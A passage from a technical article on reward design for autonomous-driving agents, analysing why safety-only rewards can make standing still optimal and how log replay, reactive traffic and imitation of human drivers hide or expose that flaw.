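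Standing still can score higher than driving even without a collision penalty. In a simplified version of the Roach reward, speed, position and orientation each give up to 1 point per step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a car parked correctly in its lane scores 2,000 points if nothing ends the episode early, and a perfect driver scores 3,000. An inexperienced agent that drives perfectly until it crashes at step 500 scores only 1,500, because the crash ends the episode. Driving scores higher than parking only if the agent survives for more than about 667 steps.

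An agent can more easily learn to drive instead of standing still if it is rewarded for each stretch of road, because it then earns something before it can finish a trip. Jaeger and colleagues say that a crash penalty must be small enough not to punish an agent for starting to drive. They deduct 1 point for a crash and give 100 for a full route, so an agent early in training that covers 2 per cent of the route and then crashes still scores higher than one that stays parked.

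Language-model agents can also learn to do nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained such agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks, with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each forbidden action, such as acting before a required check. When they removed the completion reward and kept the penalty, task success fell to zero on every seed, while agents trained without the penalty continued to make progress. They call this the "inaction trap". Results at larger scales varied a lot between runs, so Li and Shi claim only the general pattern, not its size. The trap can also occur when the completion reward is present: if every attempt at a task fails, they all receive the same completion reward, and the penalty alone pushes the agent to do less. Penalties did not always make agents passive, though. On a benchmark of real shell commands, agents trained with both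 the reward and the penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for completion, and took about three times as many productive actions. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks.

### How to tell a true optimum from a local one

A researcher cannot tell from watching an agent stand still whether its reward or its training is at fault. To find out, the researcher can run a different behaviour, such as a rule-based driver's, in the same scenes and add up its return under the same reward. If the alternative scores higher than the stopped agent, standing still was not optimal and the training is at fault. If it scores lower, some other behaviour might still outscore the stopped agent, unless the researcher can prove that the agent's return is the highest possible. Under a safety-only reward, the highest possible return is zero, and a safely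 parked car achieves it.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, works through an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, paying 0.1 per step. The goal is eight steps away and pays 10. A pit is four steps away, and entering it also ends the episode. Jueng first changed the pit's value from −10 to +5, and the agent learned to walk into it on all ten seeds. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth

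pit: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × 5 = 4.00  
goal: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38

The goal is worth more, so the agent had failed to find the best behaviour. The pit was closer and ended each episode before the agent could discover the goal. Jueng then raised the pit's value to 20. The agent again walked into it on all ten seeds, but this was now the best behaviour, because the pit was worth 16.86, more than the goal. The pit becomes the better choice when its value rises above 7.774. Jueng reports at first mistaking the +5 case for a badly written reward.

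The comparison has to use the discount factor from training. With a factor of 0.80, the +5 pit is worth 2.32 and the goal 1.70, so entering the pit becomes the best behaviour without any change to the rewards. A driving agent that looks trapped when a researcher adds up its undiscounted rewards may therefore be behaving optimally under its training objective.

The Roach agents that did not drive can be compared with the agents that Jaeger and colleagues trained with the smaller mini-batch. The relevant measure is each group's discounted return under the Roach reward, not the driving score of 34 that the second group achieved, because the agents were not trained to maximize the driving score.

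Waiting at green lights is harder to classify, because the answer can depend on how well the agent drives. Suppose again that each of the three terms gives up to 1 point per step, that lights are red 80 per cent of the time, and that the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that waits forever averages 2.8 points per step, for a discounted total of about 280. An agent that drives and gets the full 3 points per step, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of a crash that ends the episode, can expect a total of about 273. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it can expect about 297. Waiting is therefore the better choice only for the agent that crashes more often, which would fit the way many of the Roach agents stopped waiting as training went on.

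## What changes when other road users react

The calculations so far used fixed values for the two crash risks, p for driving and q for standing still. When other road users react, both risks depend on what they do. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead and brakes in time brings q close to zero, and a driver who slows to let someone in lowers p. Under a safety-only reward, the fall in q matters more because it makes standing still nearly free of penalty, while the fall in p can at best make driving as good as standing still.

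In self-play, the other drivers also change during training. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that early policies behave almost randomly and then become more competent. At first, vehicles that cannot yet steer may hit a parked car, so standing still is risky. That risk shrinks as the vehicles learn to avoid obstacles. With a safety-only reward, once every vehicle has stopped, none can gain by setting off.

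In the Tartu training runs of Sisask and colleagues, vehicles whose weight on collisions was below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a careful driver among careless ones has a crash risk that its own care cannot remove.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

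Suppose two cars meet at opposite ends of a gap that is wide enough for only one of them. Each chooses, at the same moment, whether to go or to wait. With penalties only, the payoffs are as follows, with this car's payoff first:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| This car waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Waiting is never worse than going, and it is better whenever there is a chance that the other car will go. Mutual waiting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither car can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also an equilibrium for one car to go while the other waits, but only if the waiting car never goes by mistake. If it does so once in a hundred times, the other car's expected reward is -0.01 for going and 0 for waiting. Learning agents make such mistakes constantly because their actions are partly random, so mutual waiting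 is the only equilibrium that remains.

Now pay a car w for passing while the other waits. This turns the meeting into the game of Chicken, which takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each car now does best by doing the opposite of the other. There are two equilibria in which one car goes and the other waits, and a mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the other car goes with probability g, the expected payoffs are

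going: (1 − g)w − g  
waiting: 0

A car has no reason to prefer either choice when these are equal, which happens at g = w/(1 + w). The mixed equilibrium then looks like this:

| w | Each car goes | Both wait | One passes | Both go and crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 83% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A small reward leaves the cars stuck most of the time, and a large one gets them moving but makes them crash. In both cases, each car's expected return is exactly zero, the same as if it had never approached the gap.

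The cars would do better if one always went and the other always waited, but this requires a way to determine which one goes. Two cars that run the same policy and see mirror images of the same scene have the same probability of going, so the policy cannot assign them different roles. If one car is closer or faster, the policy can learn to use that difference to determine which car goes.

Real cars that both wait can also try again a moment later. Suppose they repeat the choice at every step until somebody goes, and that a car which lets the other through passes one step later and collects w then. If V is the value of the meeting to each car, the mixed equilibrium requires

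V = (1 − g)w − g = γ[gw + (1 − g)V]

With a discount factor of 0.99 and w = 1, each car goes with a probability of about 6.6 per cent per step. At least one car moves after about 8 steps on average, and 3.4 per cent of meetings end in a crash. With w = 0.1, the stand-off lasts about 20 steps on average, and 1.3 per cent of meetings end in a crash. Without discounting, a car loses no reward by letting the other go first, so neither moves. With w = 0, the stand-off never ends, whatever the discount factor.

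### Stand-offs and yielding in the Tartu study

The Tartu agents earn reward for reaching points along the route, so their game was closer to Chicken than to the penalties-only game. They still got stuck in 17 per cent of the CARLA scenarios. In some of these, the policy pulled out to pass the vehicle in front while another vehicle approached. Both braked in time to avoid a collision, and then neither did anything to resolve the stand-off. In others, the policy stopped halfway through a tight turn that it had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to the policy never having trained on CARLA's maps. They do not report how often each problem occurred, so stand-offs occurred in at most 17 per cent of the scenarios.

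Self-play does not always have this result. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose results the Tartu team was trying to reproduce, had a blocking rate of zero on all three CARLA benchmarks in their comparison. Its network was about ten times larger and it had trained on CARLA maps, so it is hard to tell why it kept moving.

Sisask and colleagues tested the Tartu policy in 63 scenarios where two cars, both running the policy, approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided at constant speed. None did, but in 59 per cent of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way despite having priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in just one scenario. The policy evidently used some other rule to decide who went first, and any rule works if both cars share it. Most human drivers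 on a main road expect cars on the side road to wait, so a car that pulls out in front of them is safe only if they brake.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. In 11 per cent of the 56 Waymax failures they reviewed, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. IDM, which drove the other cars, is poorly suited to simulating these encounters because it reacts to the vehicle ahead and does not adjust to one edging in from the side.

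Pedestrians, by contrast, walked fixed paths in training and never gave way. At 64 crosswalks, the policy let a walking pedestrian go first in 85 per cent of cases, mostly by driving past behind them. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in only 39 per cent of cases. This may be because the policy had learned to yield to people who will not stop and to go ahead of anyone already standing still.

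### Pushing in because others brake

The opposite fault to standing still is to drive as if everyone else will get out of the way. Suppose an agent can merge into a gap that is too short unless the driver behind brakes, and that this driver brakes with probability b. If the agent earns w for merging and loses 1 in a crash, then

pushing in: bw − (1 − b)  
staying put: 0

Pushing in is better whenever b is greater than 1/(1 + w). The other driver therefore has to brake more than half the time when w = 1, and more than 91 per cent of the time when w = 0.1. Raising the collision penalty to 10 moves the 91 per cent threshold to 99 per cent, which helps if other drivers sometimes fail to react. In a simulation where they always brake in time, the size of the collision penalty makes no difference because the agent never incurs it.

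The agent's return includes no penalty for making another driver brake hard when it pushes in. It also includes no penalty for parking in a lane and holding up everyone behind. Whether the agent parks or pushes in depends on whether it is also rewarded for making progress.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies by self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policies drove fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other vehicles. Their episodes lasted 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for policies that were also trained to stay close to a small sample of human driving. The policies trained with human data kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rush to discounting, which makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, whereas most people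 are content to arrive on time.

The aggressive policies were trained among copies of themselves, and they collided in 1.0 per cent of test scenes when copies drove all the vehicles. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving instead, the policies collided in 2.7 per cent of scenes and were at fault in 2.1 per cent. Some increase is to be expected, because replayed vehicles cannot brake in response to others. But policies trained with 30 minutes of human driving were at fault in only 0.7 per cent of scenes with the same replayed vehicles, so a good part of the problem lay in how the aggressive policies drove.

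A designer can also charge the agent directly for the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that planners which predict how people will react had begun to cut them off and inch forward at intersections. Their remedy adds a courtesy term to the car's cost:

courtesy cost = max(0, the other driver's cost − that driver's cost in an alternative situation)

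A weight on this term sets how much it influences the car's driving. In simulated lane changes, a selfish car merged close in front of the other driver, who had to brake. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap, and when the other driver was going faster, it merged behind instead. In a left turn across traffic, the selfish car turned at once, while the courteous one waited. Adding the term also brought predicted trajectories closer to those of real drivers in a motorway dataset.

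The penalty for inconveniencing another driver depends on which alternative the car's behaviour is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does all it can to help, or the car carries on as before. When another driver wanted to turn right in front of the car, it slowed down under the first two comparisons but went first under the third. If a parked car blocks a lane, comparison with its absence produces a penalty for the queue, while comparison with carrying on as before produces none, since the car was already stopped. A car parked in a lay-by inconveniences nobody and receives no penalty under any of the three. Adding courtesy to a safety-only reward would therefore get the car out of other people's way but would not give it a reason to drive.

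### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a related failure in robots that plan paths through crowds, called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner calculates that "all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes needless detours. A usable path typically exists, but the planner cannot find it.

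*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that predicting people's movements more accurately is not enough to keep a robot from freezing in dense crowds. Many researchers had tried to improve predictions because freezing was usually blamed on uncertainty. When a planner predicts each person separately, the predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. But freezing can occur even with perfect predictions. The planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, where the cost is the path's length plus penalties for collisions, and that path still has to fit through the space people leave free. In a fixed area, more people leave less space, so the cost of even the best path keeps rising as the crowd grows, and uncertainty can only raise it further.

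People adjust their movements to the robot's, so it is a mistake to treat those movements as settled before the robot has moved. People walking shoulder to shoulder, for example, will usually make room for somebody coming the other way. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not account for this moved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

One possible correction is to assume that everyone will make way for whatever path the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it would produce an overaggressive and potentially dangerous robot, which is the pushing-in fault again. The alternative that he and Krause proposed treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's paths together. It multiplies the separate predictions by a factor for every pair at every time step:

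1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths coincide and close to 1 if they stay well apart. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone therefore changes course a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. If someone clearly isn't giving way, new observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them.

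Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces figures showing that 19 per cent of 108 runs with the fullest version of the cooperative planner were unsafe, compared with 63 per cent of 126 runs with a planner that ignored cooperation. Every planner consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

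A frozen robot and an agent with a safety-only reward may look identical, but they need different fixes. The robot's cost function includes the length of its path, so it has a reason to reach its goal. It stops because it mispredicts what other people will do, and correcting those predictions gets it moving. For the agent, even if a crowd parted perfectly and p fell to zero, driving would only earn the same reward as standing still.

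Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats that perfect individual prediction is not enough without a model of cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) has a more modest goal, which is to make robots freeze less often in crowds of up to one person per square metre without relying on anyone to cooperate. It concedes that avoiding freezing completely in denser crowds is hard. Trautman and Patel also tried two planners trained by deep reinforcement learning in simulation. CADRL froze, while SARL kept moving but collided too often to deploy. They suggest that a different reward function or training regime might make SARL safer.

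Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) note in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that robots perform badly near people well before a crowd is dense enough to stop them. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway with room for both. A planner that predicts the pedestrian's path first and then plans around it yields the doorway needlessly. A planner that works out both paths together, but assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to deviate stays as it was in the open room, predicts that the pedestrian will rush the gap and plans a similar rush. The two pass comfortably only when the planner models that willingness as changing during the approach. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a planner can account for cooperation and still model it incorrectly.

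All these remedies rely on people to cooperate, but people can also take advantage of a machine that always gives way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how pedestrians learn that they can step in front of such a vehicle whenever they like, until it makes no progress. In the game at the narrow gap, taking advantage of the car is the best response if it is certain to wait.

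*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) develops Sequential Chicken, a model of junctions and crossings without signs. The two sides approach each other over a row of squares, and on each turn both choose to advance one square or two. The model measures delay in seconds and counts a collision as a fixed number of seconds lost. Working backwards from the meeting point gives the equilibrium at every distance. The chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the two get closer, but some chance of not yielding always remains, which gives the other side a reason to yield. Many people would object to a car that deliberately keeps a small risk of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat could be milder, such as coming uncomfortably close.

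In a test of the model, 27 pedestrians each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts, and they were more likely to have yielded at closer distances, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, a collision was only as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, and an operator on board could cut the power at any time. The operator did so three times, and each of those pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose. The experiment is decent evidence that people bargain with a slow vehicle in roughly this way, but the 3-second figure cannot be applied to a street where the car could injure them.

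## How log replay hides the failure

In log replay, no other driver yields, waits or brakes for the learning car, so if it stops in its lane, the vehicle behind usually drives into it. The learning car loses a point for the collision and learns to keep moving, even though its reward contains no term for progress. If the vehicles behind could brake for it, the best policy under the same reward might be to park.

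### The car behind that cannot brake

Suppose that driving ends in a crash with probability p = 0.01, and that 30 per cent of cars that stop in their lane have a follower close enough to reach them before the episode ends. In replay, every one of those followers crashes into the stopped car, so q = 0.3. The expected returns are

driving: −0.01  
parking: −0.3

Driving scores much higher than parking. If every follower brakes in time, q falls to 0 and parking scores higher, even though the reward and the agent's skill haven't changed. Parking scores higher only when q is below p, so followers would have to avoid more than 29 of every 30 of these crashes.

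Jaeger and colleagues write that in reactive traffic, a policy that always stays still would be optimal under the distance-based reward of Lu and colleagues. They think the model learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers and because replayed cars crash into a stationary car.

To avoid being hit from behind, the learning car has to cover a minimum distance. Suppose the recorded driver travels at a steady 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. In replay, that car stays 15 metres behind the recorded driver's position, wherever the learning car is. If the learning car keeps to the lane, the follower hits it as soon as it falls 15 metres behind the recording. Over ten seconds the human driver covers 100 metres, so the learning car has to cover more than 85. The replayed traffic therefore has the same effect as a progress term requiring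 85 per cent of the human driver's distance, even though the designer never wrote one.

Slowing down gently does not prevent the collision. If the learning car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs five seconds to stop, but the follower hits it after 3.9 seconds, when the learning car is still moving at 2.3 metres per second.

The strength of this pressure depends on the discount factor. At ten steps per second, the crash is 39 steps away when the car begins to brake. At that moment, the crash counts for 68 per cent of its full penalty with γ = 0.99, but only 4 per cent with γ = 0.92. An agent trained with the lower factor gains little by staying ahead of another car until that car is close behind.

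Replay can also help an agent whose reward does include progress. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of their agent on the sum of progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort, weighted in the same proportions as in the nuPlan score. A stationary car can earn every part except progress, so not driving is a local optimum. PPO escaped it early in training. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to nuPlan's recordings, in which the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed vehicles can hit it if it stops. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same reward made the agent drive worse, and they advise against using it in general.

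Training on nuPlan did not count collisions that happened while the learning car was moving slower than 0.05 metres per second, because replayed traffic makes some of them unavoidable. If this rule also applied to the version with the summed reward, a stopped car lost nothing when another vehicle hit it. Replay could then discourage stopping only while the car was still slowing down. In the example above, the follower hits the car before it has stopped, so the collision counts. If the car braked twice as hard, it would stop after 2.5 seconds and receive no penalty when the follower hit it a quarter of a second later.

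### Where a car can stop safely in replay

Log replay gives the car no reason to move on an empty road, because q is zero whether or not other drivers can brake. The same is true for the last car in a line of traffic, or for a car when the one behind it turned onto another road in the recording.

A car that starts parked at the kerb is also safe. No recorded vehicle drove through that space while the recorded car stood there, so none will in replay. If the human driver later pulled out, the space remains safe unless another vehicle then used it. A moving car can become similarly safe by pulling into a lay-by that no recorded vehicle entered.

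The agent can see whether another vehicle is behind it, so it can learn to behave differently in each case. With a safety-only reward and enough training in replay, the best policy may be to drive in dense traffic and stop on quiet roads. A designer who tested such an agent mainly in busy scenes, which researchers tend to select, might never see it stop.

### Rear-end collisions and passive planners

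Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested whether simulated traffic stops for an obstacle. They trained a neural network, SimNet, on up to 1,000 hours of recordings from Lyft's self-driving cars to set the steering and speed of every surrounding vehicle at each step. They then placed a stationary car in front of a moving one and measured the share of scenes without a collision. Log replay scored 0. SimNet scored 0.95 after training on 10 hours of data, and 0.97 after 100 or 1,000 hours.

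If followers failed to stop only 3 per cent of the time, q in the running example would fall from 0.3 to 0.009. That is slightly less than the driving risk of 0.01, so parking would become the better choice.

Bergamini and colleagues also ran one planner in both kinds of traffic. The planner had learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to choose the actions that human drivers took. The errors they counted differed mainly in two categories:

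| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |

Some of the rear collisions in replay were false alarms, in which the planner drove slightly slower than the recorded driver and the car behind ran into it. Others happened because the planner failed to set off at a green light. Replay recorded these failures as rear collisions, a label that suggests the other driver was to blame. In SimNet, the car behind waited, so the test could record the planner's passiveness.

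This relabelling cannot account for the whole increase, because passiveness errors rose by 92 while rear collisions fell by only 58. Bergamini and colleagues looked at individual scenes and found that the planner would not set off at an intersection if the cars around it were standing still. It had learned to treat their movement as a signal to go. In replay the signal always comes, because the neighbouring cars set off when they did in the recording. In SimNet, the planner and the car behind it wait for each other. SimNet's own vehicles, which also learned from recordings, have the same fault.

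This planner had no reward, so the experiment does not test the safety-only reward. It does show that log replay can keep an evaluator from noticing that a car is passive, as well as discourage an agent from becoming passive.

Lu and colleagues found many related collisions when they sorted 40 failures from each of two agents in difficult scenes by cause. One agent, BC-SAC, combined imitation with their safety-only reward, and the other, MGAIL, used only imitation. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle hit the agent's car because the car was no longer where the recorded driver had been. MGAIL more often clipped something while moving (16 failures to BC-SAC's 8) or left the road (8 to 2).

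These are shares of failures, and BC-SAC failed less often than MGAIL in difficult scenes like these. On the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, BC-SAC's failure rate was 2.6 per cent and MGAIL's was 4.2 per cent. If the same shares applied there, replayed vehicles would have hit BC-SAC in about 1 per cent of drives and MGAIL in about 0.6 per cent. The gap is therefore smaller than 15 against 6 suggests, and the sample is small. The category also covers any departure from the recording, including driving too fast or in another lane, so the 15 collisions cannot all count as evidence that the car had slowed down.

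The rear-end collision described earlier is a clearer example. Lu and colleagues' agent trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed in an intersection and was hit from behind, while BC-SAC kept its speed in the same scene and got through. An agent that learns from such crashes will learn not to slow there, even though the driver behind might have braked on a real road.

### How many replay collisions a reaction prevents

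Two recent studies measured how many collisions disappear when the surrounding vehicles can respond. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios, built from nuPlan recordings, in which the self-driving car departs from what the human driver did. In 937 scenarios, it follows roughly the same path at a different speed, for instance because it slows down or stops. In the others, it takes a different direction or position across the road.

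When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, at least one of them collided with the car in 83 per cent of scenarios. The scenarios were selected for conflicts that replayed traffic would handle badly, so the rate would be different for a typical planner. A planner proposed the departures, a set of rules removed those that caused too little interaction, and people checked the rest.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues then let six learned traffic models control the other vehicles. They counted the vehicles that were at fault in a collision with the self-driving car:

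| Traffic | At-fault vehicles per scenario |
|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.62 |
| VBD | 0.23 |
| MTR | 0.15 |
| SMART, CATK and TrajTok | 0.14 each |

The best models prevented about 86 per cent of these collisions. They did far better when they also controlled the self-driving car, with only about 0.01 at-fault vehicles per scenario. A model that controls all the traffic can prevent unexpected behaviour, so it may look realistic in that kind of test and still fail to brake for a learning agent that stops without warning.

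Baidu ran a similar comparison with the driving software from its Apollo Go robotaxis. *Apollo World* (2026), by the company's World Model Team, describes simulated road users that have learned to respond to the robotaxi and to one another. On an ordinary test set, the software completed 92.3 per cent of scenes without a collision in replay and 98.9 per cent with the reactive road users, which prevented 87 per cent of the replay collisions. On a second set, of recorded traffic conflicts, every scene ended in a collision in replay, and the reactive road users prevented 94 per cent of those collisions.

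A collision that happens in replay but disappears in reactive traffic may still be the result of bad driving by the robotaxi. It may have forced its way in, and the reactive vehicles may have braked to let it. The Baidu figures do not separate these cases from those in which a replayed vehicle drove into a car that was merely slow.

If reactions removed the same shares of crashes into stopped cars, q in the running example would fall from 0.3 to 0.04 or 0.02. Both are still above p = 0.01, so driving would remain the better choice. Traffic that reacts most of the time can still hide the flaw, as long as its remaining failures make stopping riskier than driving.

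The designer can also change how readily the traffic gives way. In another test of dense encounters, *Apollo World* reports that the simulated road users collided with the robotaxi at a rate of 2.1 per cent on the most conservative setting, 3.8 per cent on the default and 15.6 per cent on the most aggressive. An agent trained with the same safety-only reward might park in the most conservative traffic but drive in the most aggressive.

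### The nuPlan scores in replayed and reactive traffic

nuPlan can run the same scenes with replayed traffic and with IDM traffic. Jaeger and colleagues tested several planners both ways on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. They also tested a car that simply follows the human driver's recorded path. All scores run from 0 to 100, and each cell gives the result in replay first and in reactive traffic second:

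| Driver | Overall | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.5 → 80.3 | 98.8 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 → 92.1 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 92.1 → 90.3 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 91.3 → 90.6 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.4 → 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 → 82.7 | 95.9 → 93.1 | 94.2 → 85.9 |
| PLUTO without post-processing (imitation) | 88.7 → 78.0 | 95.8 → 96.7 | 89.4 → 74.6 |
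| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 → 76.1 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 90.7 → 77.2 |

The human path loses 13 points, even though the driving is identical in both tests. Its scores for progress, comfort, speed and staying on the road do not change. Only the collision and time-to-collision scores, which depend on other vehicles, fall much.

The likely reason is that in the reactive test, the human driver's car is the one that cannot respond. The vehicles around it now follow the centres of their lanes at speeds set by the IDM formula, so they are no longer where the human driver saw them. If the car ahead brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a real driver would brake too, but the human driver's car runs into it and nuPlan counts the collision as the fault of the car behind. The drop therefore measures how far the IDM traffic has moved away from the recording. Errors in following the path do not explain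 it, because the score still fell from 96.4 to 82.0 when the simulator placed the car exactly on the human path.

The imitation planners PlanTF and PLUTO instead lose points on progress. In reactive traffic they avoid at-fault collisions slightly more often, but their progress scores fall by 13 and 15 points, respectively. nuPlan's "making progress" factor, which is meant to detect cars that get stuck, falls from about 99 to 90 for PlanTF and to 88 for PLUTO.

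Jaeger and colleagues point out that IDM vehicles often block the road, which makes progress harder for every planner. But PDM-Closed lost only 2 points of progress and CaRL only 3, so blocked roads are probably not the whole explanation. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DriveMLP* that imitation planners rely on correlations between the recorded movements of nearby cars and the right action, and that these correlations no longer hold once the cars react. Bergamini and colleagues' planner, which waited for nearby cars to move, had this problem.

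An agent can score well in reactive traffic even if its reward was flawed, because its policy no longer changes after training. An agent that learned in replay to stay ahead of the car behind will keep doing so among cars that can brake. In a comparison by Canevaro and colleagues, an agent trained with a version of Lu and colleagues' mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning scored 77.2 in replay and 78.1 in reactive traffic. To expose the flaw, a researcher has to train the agent in reactive traffic or work out what reward a parked car would get there.

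### The case for replay

Replayed vehicles move exactly as people drove them, which is realistic at least while the learning car stays close to the recording. Reactive models are less accurate in that situation. When the self-driving car followed its recorded path exactly, SimNet's vehicles were still an average of 3 metres from their true positions after five seconds. Replay was a reasonable choice for Lu and colleagues because imitation discouraged their agent from straying far from the recording, though they recommend reactive traffic for future work.

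Canevaro and colleagues have a further reason to use replay. Their reward pays the agent for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed:

reward = α₃ exp(−α₁ δ/κ) + (1 − α₃) exp(−α₂ |v − v\*|)

Here δ is the agent's distance from the human driver's position at that moment, κ is how far the human driver moved during the step, v is the agent's speed and v\* is the human driver's speed. The α values set how strict each part is and how much it counts. If the other vehicles reacted to the agent, the human driver's path might no longer be sensible to follow. For example, a gap that the human driver used could have closed. In replay the gap opens on time, so the path remains a valid target.

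DriveMLP, the small network trained this way, had no reactive vehicles in its training. It scored 90.4 in replay and 86.5 in reactive traffic, a drop of about 4 points. In the same study, four imitation planners that had learned directly from recordings dropped by 7 to 11 points. On another set of nuPlan scenes, DriveMLP scored slightly higher in reactive traffic than in replay. Training in replay therefore does not always make an agent dependent on replay.

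This result does not show that a safety-only reward works, because DriveMLP's reward depends on keeping up with a human driver. If that driver travels at 10 metres per second and the agent stands still, the agent falls another metre behind every tenth of a second, and the position part of its reward soon drops to nearly zero. Standing still therefore scores badly whenever the human driver moved, so this reward doesn't have the flaw that replay would hide.

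Tests of reactive training have also given mixed results. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, object to replay because an agent can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open, without learning to negotiate for space. They trained a model to imitate human driving among replayed vehicles, reactive ones, or an even mixture. They then measured how often it collided within six seconds, depending on how often it updated its plan:

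| Time between updates | Trained in replay | Trained in reactive traffic | Trained in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.38% | 2.24% | 2.18% |
| 1 second | 2.24% | 2.10% | 2.00% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.08% | 3.35% | 3.10% |

Reactive training did better than replay at most update rates but worse at the fastest. It led to at least 23 per cent fewer collisions in the first second of each run, but replay did better in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their reactive vehicles drift or become too passive over time, whereas replayed ones stay assertive. Most of the overall differences are about the size of the variation between training runs. All the tests used replayed traffic, which may have favoured the models trained in it.

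Mixing replay with traffic that brakes may improve driving skill, but it would still hide the flaw in a safety-only reward. If half the episodes use replay with q = 0.3 and the other half use traffic that always brakes, the average q is 0.15, far above the driving risk of 0.01. As long as the agent cannot tell which kind of traffic it is in, driving is the better choice. Parking would be better only if fewer than one episode in 30 used replay. Jaeger and colleagues trained their nuPlan agents in an even mixture, but they also rewarded progress.

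The Waymax paper comes closest to a direct test of the false pressure to keep moving. It trained agents on penalties alone, some in replay and some in IDM traffic. The replay-trained agents drove about a fifth farther than the others, which is consistent with replay pushing agents to keep moving. But the agents trained in IDM traffic did not stop either, so replay cannot be the only reason the agents kept moving. Both groups started in the middle of recorded traffic, often at speed, and neither had learned the optimal behaviour.

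## How imitation of human drivers hides the failure

Both replayed traffic and imitation kept Lu and colleagues' agent, BC-SAC, moving. Its training encouraged it to choose the actions that human drivers had chosen, and the drivers in the recordings were mostly moving. Imitation can therefore substitute for a progress reward when the reward function doesn't include one.

### The two parts of the objective

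BC-SAC looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ × E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the expected return under the safety-only reward. The second part, behaviour cloning, averages the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the actions a that people took in recorded situations s. The logarithm is 0 if the policy is certain to do what the human did, −0.7 if it would do so half the time, and −4.6 if it would do so once in a hundred times. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts.

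Suppose human drivers keep going in 90 per cent of the recorded moments and wait in the other 10 per cent. A policy that goes with probability 0.9 averages −0.33 on the imitation term, which is the log-probability of the human's action. A policy that nearly always stands still, going with probability 0.01, averages −4.15. With λ at 0.013, this difference changes the objective by about 0.05.

Now add that gain to the running example, in which a driven trip ends in a crash with probability 0.01 and nobody hits a parked car:

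driving: −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04  
parking: 0

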